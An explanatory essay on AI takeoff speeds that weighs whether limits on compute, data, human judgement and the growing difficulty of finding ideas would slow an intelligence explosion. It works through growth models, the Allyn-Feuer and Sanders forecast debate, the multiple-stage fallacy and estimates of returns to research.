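# Whether bottlenecks in compute, data and research slow an AI intelligence explosion

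## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could slow it?

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems improving AI. AI research is largely thinking. If AI systems could do that thinking, they could help build better systems, which would be better researchers, and progress might keep getting faster. Sceptics mostly accept that AI could help build better AI, but they doubt that progress would keep getting faster. Research also needs computer chips, data, experiments and judgement, and a shortage of any of them could hold progress to something like its ordinary pace.

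### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Good (1959) had already argued that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, its owners could have it design a better one, and that the time between having no very good machines and having a great many would be very short.

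"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine guarantees one more step, but the step after that might take longer. Suppose each generation is more intelligent than the last, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grows even faster. Each generation would still produce a better successor, but the gaps between generations would lengthen and there would be no explosion. The argument therefore works only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

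Good came closest to that premise in an aside about cost. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to make humans by ordinary reproduction. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no evidence for this guess about how quickly the difficulty rises with intelligence. Most of the present debate is an attempt to measure that increase.

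### How AI progress is made today

A modern AI model is a huge set of numbers that computers adjust until the model predicts its training data well and succeeds at practice tasks. Much of AI research is a search for ways to improve this training process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how that search works at the company, which makes ChatGPT. Researchers design a possible improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

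AI already does a good deal of this work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

The thinking in this process, such as finding out why a training run crashed, is *cognitive labour*, whether a person or an AI agent does it. Computing power, or *compute*, has several uses. *Training compute* goes into the final model that a company releases. *Experimental compute* goes into testing ideas, for instance by training a dozen small models to see which of a dozen changes helps. *Inference compute* runs finished models, whether to answer a chatbot user's question or to power an agent that writes research code. *The Economics of Recursive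 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put only 10% of its 2024 research compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

*Data* is the material that the model learns from: text from the web, say, or programming problems with answers that a computer can check.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the same result needs half the compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times as much. The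 measure treats better software as equivalent to more chips, an assumption that is convenient but disputed.

Capability has no natural unit, so the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. *Uplift* measures how much faster people work with AI. A programmer who uses AI to finish in one day what would otherwise take four has an uplift of 4. Research as a whole usually speeds up by less, because human labour is only one of its inputs.

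### Automation, acceleration and infinity

People often conflate different meanings of "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for an AI system that, "given enough compute", designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Other writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most tools in history.

*Full automation* of AI research means AI does all of the work. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly different threshold, *automatability*, which is met when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at an equal cost. A company could pass that threshold and still keep its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

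*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.

The most extreme claim is that AI capability would reach infinity by a particular date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case, though most writers use it for any runaway rise in capability.

A little algebra shows how the claims come apart. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

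$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity. If $A$ is 1% higher, improvements arrive about $\varepsilon$% faster. The proportional growth rate is then $A^{\varepsilon-1}$ times a constant, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the doubling before it. Starting from a first doubling that takes twelve months:

| $\varepsilon$ | Months for each successive doubling | Result |
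|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | Progress continues but slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Acceleration, with infinitely many doublings inside 24 months |

Full automation does not settle which row applies, and a laboratory with no human researchers could still be in the top one. Replacing people with many fast AI researchers would speed up progress at first, perhaps cutting the first doubling of efficiency from twelve months to one. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 from then on, the next four doublings would take about 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 months. Efficiency would still rise 32-fold in just over eleven months, but the pace would be falling the whole time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes the same pattern of an initial speed-up that may fade if the feedback is too weak.

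Acceleration can also occur without full automation. It requires only that $\varepsilon$ exceed 1 while the number of people stays fixed, and those people may still be doing part of the work. Capability can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. If successive doublings took 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on), each would be faster than the last, but their total time would grow without limit, so capability would not reach infinity by any date. This can happen when $\varepsilon$ stays above 1 but drifts down towards it. In any real system, physical limits would stop growth before infinity.

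In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, regardless of who does the research. The second is a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its two links, so weakening either link weakens the whole loop. Either link can weaken over time, so a laboratory's progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. For example, suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI drives the cost of that part to zero, the total cost falls only by half.

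Much of the literature expresses the threshold in terms of the *returns to research*, $r$, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if doubling total effort doubles efficiency one and a half times, $r$ is 1.5. When AI supplies all the effort and nothing else runs short, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Whether ideas get harder to find quickly enough to push $r$ below 1 is an empirical question.

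### Three feedback loops

Good thought a machine might improve itself by "acquiring new equipment", whereas most recent scenarios begin with software. Forethought separates three loops.

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways of using a finished model. The improvements go into a new model, which looks for the next ones.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Existing factories then make better chips, and better chips make better AI.
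- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which includes mining the raw materials and constructing the factories.

The software loop would be the fastest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, and adjusting an already trained model takes much less time. A new chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because factories must first adopt it and then produce enough chips to be useful. Building new factories takes years.

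Software research would probably also be the first to run without people. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research is harder to automate because it happens at other companies, often relies on knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and requires physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

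In a *software intelligence explosion*, better algorithms and data alone drive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. This version could arrive most suddenly, and most of the bottleneck arguments are about it. If the software loop proved too weak on its own, the chip loops might still accelerate progress later and more gradually. Better AI also earns money that buys more chips, even while people still design and build the chips.

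### Fast and slow takeoff

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly that level to AI far beyond it. In ordinary usage, a fast takeoff takes months and a slow one takes many years.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "slow" differently. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects world output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Output that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year. At the roughly 3% growth of recent decades, doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest global growth on record, and even faster growth would follow. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of takeoff, considers "slow" a misnomer for this kind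 of scenario. A second essay from the same site, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still too steep to ski.

Christiano's test also measures the economy, which may grow at a different pace from AI itself. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its effect on the world grows. These rates can differ a lot, as the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and its output triples every year while the rest stays constant. World output grows by 2% in the first year and by 90% in the fifth, though AI's growth rate hasn't changed. So two people can agree about the technology and still disagree about whether takeoff is fast.

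### The proposed bottlenecks

A shortage of one input matters less if another can replace it. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output. For example, a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. The main inputs that could limit AI progress in this way are described below.

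- Harder ideas. Once researchers have found the easy improvements, each further one may cost more effort. This acts on the software and chip technology loops, and it would apply even if nothing else were scarce.
- Experimental compute, in the software loop. A million AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas on might achieve little.
- Inference compute, also in the software loop, because it limits how many AI researchers can work at once and how long each can think.
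- Training compute. Some better algorithms may pay off only in very large models, so that the software loop stalls unless the chip loops keep supplying it.
- Data, which acts on the software loop at the point where better algorithms have to become a more capable model.
- Human judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that AI's recent gains are concentrated in tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that agents are still poor at choosing a line of research or abandoning a failed one. This would weaken the software loop first, and chip technology too.
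- Waiting time: months for a training run in the software loop, many months to print chips in the chip technology loop, years for a factory in the chip production loop.
- Money, electricity and political consent, which bear mainly on chip production and on the data centres that house the chips.

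## Do several hard steps add up to a long timeline?

Even if no single shortage would stop AI progress, takeoff could still be slow if it required several hard steps in sequence. Developers must first build AGI, then make it autonomous enough to work towards a goal for months without a person correcting it. They must then scale up its intelligence, which takes chips, electricity and training methods that still work in much larger systems. Finally, they must let it do research without human help, which they may be unable or unwilling to do. According to this argument, the whole process will take decades because each step is hard and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

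The most detailed argument of this kind is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They use *transformative AGI* to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They split the way there into ten steps and estimate a 0.4% chance of completing all ten by 2043. When critics questioned the estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders replied that "20 years is not a long time, much easier problems are taking longer".

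Part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case is that AI cannot speed up work that people must finish before it exists. In another comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they assumed that training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. Someone would first have to build the chip factories and power plants needed for that training, so counting on the AGI's help would be "putting the cart before the horse". Only its predecessors could help, such as better narrow AI or a human-level system that is very expensive to run, and they did not expect these systems to transform construction.

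That point about order is fair, but it depends heavily on the estimate of training compute. If AGI needs far less, it could arrive before the new factories and help build them.

### Adding up the years

One version of the argument adds durations. Suppose each of the four steps is five years' work at today's pace. The total depends on how the steps relate to each other:

| How the steps relate | Years for each step | Total |
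|---|---|---|
| Strict sequence, no help from earlier steps | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 years |
| Strict sequence, each finished step doubles the pace of the rest | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 | about 9.4 years |
| All four side by side | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 years |

The steps are equally hard in every row, so showing that each step is hard does not show that the whole process takes 20 years.

The middle row is the usual fast-takeoff reply. An AI system that can work alone for a day is useful for building one that can work alone for a month. But the doubling is an assumption, and rising difficulty could cancel it, just as it could in Good's argument. If the four steps would take 5, 10, 20 and 40 years at today's pace, the total is 75 years. If the pace doubles after each step, every step takes five years and the total is 20 years again.

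AI companies already work on some of these steps in parallel. OpenAI, for example, is working on the first, second and fourth at once, because AI agents do a good deal of its research while people are still trying to build AGI. This overlap rules out the simple 20-year schedule, but it doesn't show that the remaining work will be quick.

The second step on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, that AGI must learn faster than people do, also depends on how long training takes. Sanders said in the forum debate that if AGI arrived in 2038, only about four years would be left to train it to do nearly every human task. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose definition of slow takeoff appears above, doubted that training would take that long. People need about 20 years of experience to learn to do research and development. An AI that learned no more efficiently than a person but ran ten times as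 fast would need two years. Developers could also run tens of thousands of copies in parallel, which Christiano thought would cut the wait at least tenfold.

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but thought that contact with the real world would be the bottleneck. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a board game exactly and work out who won. Companies developing self-driving cars have to send fleets onto real roads and pay people to supervise them, because computers cannot simulate traffic that well. If an AI also has to learn from the consequences of its earlier actions, running copies in parallel helps less. I think this is the strongest part of the durations argument, because more thinking may not remove this kind of waiting.

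### Multiplying the chances

The other version multiplies probabilities. Suppose each of the four steps has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each later step is 90% likely once the one before it is done, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%.

Four steps can each be 50% likely whether or not they are independent. Suppose the first has a 50% chance, and each later step has a 90% chance if the one before it succeeds and a 10% chance if it fails. The second step's overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, and the same holds for the third and fourth. A forecaster who asks about each step separately and gets 50% every time cannot tell whether the chance that all four succeed is 6% or 36%.

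The gap arises because the four steps share many causes. A better way to train models on long tasks would bring AGI closer, make it more autonomous and make it a better researcher. Investment pays for chips, data and staff. Shared causes of failure matter too. If a collapse in funding is the main threat to every step, then funding probably held up in a world where the first step succeeds.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this in principle. Each of their figures is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones succeed:

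| Step, by 2043 | Chance given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
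| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step lowers the combined probability most. It relies on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and it requires cost efficiency to improve at least 100,000-fold. Christiano objected in the forum debate that, by this estimate, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Sanders replied that the estimate did not mean AI would be worse than brains at everything, and that early AGI would be expensive and uneven. That reply leaves open why the brain should be a good guide to the cost of the remaining tasks.

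The definition also requires much more than an intelligence explosion does. A software intelligence explosion needs no robots, and removing that step alone raises the product to 0.67%. An AI that could do the work of a leading AI researcher would also be worth running even if it cost far more than $25 an hour. The 0.4% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of fast takeoff, even for someone who accepts every number in the table.

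### How the steps have fared since 2023

Three and a half years is too short to settle a forecast for 2043, but some of the evidence behind it has changed.

The supply of chips has grown quickly. Nvidia reported revenue of about $27 billion for the whole financial year that ended in January 2023. In November 2026 it reported $115.8 billion for a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, November 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Revenue overstates the growth in computing power if prices rise, and shortages have appeared. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory-chip capacity (reported by Android Authority, December 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Still, 46% looks low for a step that has started this fast.

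In 2023 Sanders wrote that driverless cars, his main example of slow learning, were learning more slowly than human teenagers. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The same month California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The cars became good drivers but needed years on real roads, so the case supports Sanders's account of the mechanism better than it supports a long delay.

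Radiology, another of the paper's baselines, looks similar. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI improved one part of the job, and radiologists still did the rest. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026).

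No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development since the forecast, but that is weak evidence about the next 17 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that none of the three would stop it at about 60%. If the risk is spread evenly over the forecast period, the years that have passed without such a disruption raise that chance to only about 65%.

Several estimates have to change before the total probability moves much. Raising the chip and power step from 46% to 95% roughly doubles the total, to 0.8%. Raising the algorithms step to 95% as well brings it to 1.3%, above the limit in the paper's title. If the running-cost step also rises from 16% to 80%, the total is about 6.5%. So "less than 1%" depends on a few debatable numbers, but the probability of meeting this very demanding definition stays low even after some large revisions.

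### Requirements and delays

Christiano's deeper complaint was that the estimate is "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires success in every area, even though strength in one could make up for weakness in another. He compared it to adding five normally distributed quantities and asking how likely the total is to exceed its average. The chance is 50%, but someone who required each of the five to exceed its own average would multiply five 50% chances together and get about 3%.

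If a project has four steps, each with an even chance of overrunning its five-year schedule, multiplying gives a 6% chance that none overruns. But the whole project can still finish within 20 years if quick steps make up for slow ones. With symmetric uncertainty, the chance of finishing within 20 years is 50%.

Sanders answered that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, which is correct. Christiano replied that this doesn't help, because some of the multiplied events still aren't necessary for AGI. For example, a war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build, but not impossible. "These are factors you should be adding up," he wrote.

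In his reply, Sanders defined the 70% for war more carefully than the table did, as the chance that no war delays AGI *beyond 2043*. He expected that most wars would not. The step is necessary under that definition. But Christiano pointed out that 70% is the ratio between the forecast after thinking about war and the forecast before. Forecasters could make the same kind of adjustment for things that bring AGI closer, and those adjustments would be larger than 100%, so a list of only possible setbacks can only lower the estimate.

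One input can substitute for another, as better AI can for better robots. Christiano argued that very capable AI could make do with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's. The difficulty of the robot step therefore depends on how capable the AI is. Sanders thought existing bodies were inadequate for most jobs even with a human-level mind in control. He noted that companies rarely employ remote-controlled robots, though many people around the world would gladly operate them for a dollar an hour. This is good evidence about today's robots, but weaker evidence about what a large number of AI engineers could build.

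There may also be several routes to a step. Sanders struggled to see how an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. But he then suggested that it could first become excellent at AI research, use that to become excellent at many other tasks, and transfer what it had learned to teaching. Both men agreed in the end that they disagreed most about how fast AI improves itself. If it improves itself quickly, the later probabilities in the table are too low and too independent of one another, but they look much more reasonable if it does so slowly.

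### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that breaking an outcome into a long list of stages leads people to give it too low a probability. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave about 75%.

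Silver had failed to imagine how different the world would be if Trump got that far. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, and so more likely to survive the remaining stages than the forecaster first estimated. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities rarely adjust them enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

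Stages can also turn out to be optional. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a convention fight.

The last problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose an outcome has ten stages, each with a true probability of 95%. The outcome is 60% likely, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% gets 11%. Yudkowsky wrote that by adding stages, "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero".

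Six of the ten figures in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table lie between 40% and 70%. This bias would produce such figures, but honest uncertainty might too. Sanders argued that the product was small because they were uncertain about each step, and that Christiano was the more confident party. But multiplying their ten modest-looking estimates gives 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI will not arrive in time, and forecasters who are so unsure about each step should be suspicious of such a confident conclusion.

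Silver's example proves less than it may seem to. If his first four figures stand and the last two stages have a combined probability of 75%, the overall probability rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. His estimate would then have been too low by a factor of three, but Trump would still have been a long shot in August 2015.

### When multiplying is right

Some outcomes require every step on the list. A data centre, for example, needs both chips and electricity to train a model. In such cases, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the outcome, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

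Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky singled out Kaufman's estimate for ridicule. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities throughout to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. Businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and Kaufman says it does much better there than a single guess. Listing the steps also counters the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long projects will take.

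He conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and update fully on them. The website comparison is also limited because a business can count how many visitors pass each stage, but nobody has a record of past transitions to AGI.

People worried about AI also use this method. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps to estimate the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, gives a result of roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. The size of that change suggests that estimates made this way are rough, whichever side they favour.

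Kaufman's essay also gives a way to check whether estimates are consistent. If someone gives a 50% chance to a war with Russia, 50% to a war with China and 50% to any war at all, the estimates conflict unless neither war would happen without the other. Forecasters can test a chain of steps the same way by merging two steps, estimating the merged step afresh and seeing whether the total changes. If it does, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

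The fast-takeoff reply may make the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten succeed or fail together because of a shared constraint, such as a lack of chips for experiments, the chance is still about 10%. Someone who argues that AI could get around a bottleneck in many ways has to show that those ways don't all need the same scarce resource.

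### The step that AI cannot speed up

If AI makes three of the four five-year steps 100 times faster but cannot speed up the fourth, those three would take about eight weeks together, and the total would be a little over five years. Ten more five-year steps, also made 100 times faster, would add only six months. If AI could speed up all of the original four by that much, they would take about ten weeks.

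The number of hard steps matters much less than whether any step needs an input that AI can neither supply nor replace. The argument supports a timeline of decades only if one such step takes decades by itself, or if several must be done one after another with no overlap. A step that is hard for people won't necessarily take long, because AIs doing research would most shorten the steps that are hard only because they require a lot of expert thought.

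The original four steps look different under this test. Building AGI takes thinking that AI could do and experiments that need chips. Making it autonomous may take real-world feedback that can't be sped up. Scaling its intelligence takes hardware, unless better algorithms can achieve the same result with less. Letting it work without human help takes permission from its owners, who could give it within hours or withhold it for years.

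## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI can find them?

Research could slow even if AI companies had all the chips, data and electricity they wanted, because ideas may get harder to find. Economists call this diminishing returns to research. AI progress can still accelerate, but only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### More researchers for the same growth

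The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares growth in various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers behind it. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades only by adding researchers, and came to need more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

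Other fields show the same pattern. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives drug research as an example. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. In farming, rich countries raised their research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

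These comparisons depend on counting the right researchers, which is hard. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, criticise the choice of measures. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data on the US economy as a whole and found another problem. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together over 66 years that the data can hardly separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. That would be strange, but the assumption that research has an effect has to come from outside the data.

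### The Jones model

Charles Jones, one of the economists who wrote the study with Bloom, had published a simple model of research in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $A$. On the right, $I$ is the amount of research at that moment, measured, for example, by the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

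The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much having more researchers at once speeds up progress. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.

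The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. When $\lambda$ is 1, efficiency ends up proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power $r$, so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency $r$ times, as in the earlier definition.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever $\beta$ is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that past estimates of $\beta$ are above zero for both traditional industries and AI software. But if AI does the research, better algorithms also increase $I$, because the same chips can then do more research.

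### Where the threshold comes from

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this question with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose each AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of the AI workforce takes two papers. One AI needs two months to write them. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two AIs need three months for the second and four AIs need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress slows if each doubling takes more than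 twice as much work as the one before, and speeds up if it takes less than twice as much.

The general formula follows in two steps. If efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power $r$, then each doubling of efficiency requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the previous one. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So the time for each doubling is the time for the previous one multiplied by

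$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, this is $2^{0.25}$, or about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If $r$ is 1.2, it is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time. Starting from a first doubling that takes one month:

| $r$ | Months for each successive doubling | Time to a 64-fold gain | Time to a 4,096-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 … | 9.7 months | 37 months |
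| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 … | 4.6 months | 6.9 months |

In the last row, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. The terms shrink by a constant factor, so they form a geometric series:

$$1 + 0.891 + 0.891^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.891} \approx 9.2 \text{ months}$$

In the first row the terms grow, so the total has no limit.

The rows of the table diverge slowly. A 64-fold gain takes about ten months below the threshold and about five above it, and either would be extraordinarily fast by today's standards. The starting pace also matters a great deal. If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every time in the table would be twelve times longer, and even with $r$ at 1.2 a 4,096-fold gain would take almost seven years.

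The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Two participants in a forum discussion of *rebooting the singularity* debated this using an imaginary engineer called Ava. One argued that a company has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more people, while copies of Ava would all be as good as Ava, so output should rise roughly in proportion to their number. The other agreed for the first few copies but expected diminishing returns after that. The point about hiring is a good reason to think that estimates of $\lambda$ based on human data are too low for AI, but it doesn't address the possibility that many copies of Ava would have the same ideas.

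If $\lambda$ is below 1, the threshold is still $r = 1$, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. Each doubling takes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the last.

### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have tested and released improvements for more than a decade. To measure efficiency, they converted gains in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, which gave them 255 data points. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on a shared platform. They fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

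They estimated $r$ at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large enough that $r$ could be 1 or slightly more. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.39, so if Stockfish could do its own research, each doubling would take only about 6% longer than the last.

A simpler method is to divide Stockfish's annual growth in efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in testing (23%), which gives 2.4. This works when both quantities have been growing exponentially for a long time, but here the result is almost three times the more careful estimate. It is also somewhat unclear what the chess figure measures, because a count of tests is partly a count of experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas. If developers work harder when they expect quick gains, some of the apparent effect of research is also really due to good opportunities.

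For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. Because one number cannot determine several unknowns, they began with a very vague assumption about $r$, with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it on the data:

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of $r$ | 90% range |
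|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the four ranges extend below it. Only the range for SAT solvers stays above 1, and it rests on some of the weakest data. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining the usual two-year doubling for chips with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The ranges also depend on the Jones model being right, which nobody can check with a single data point.

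Forethought started from these estimates, so its conclusion is not independent evidence. It gave the most weight to computer vision, and mentioned preliminary work by Epoch AI suggesting that $r$ is at least as high for language models. It also looked at algorithms in general. Across many families, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests an $r$ of about 4, but the same shortcut failed for chess.

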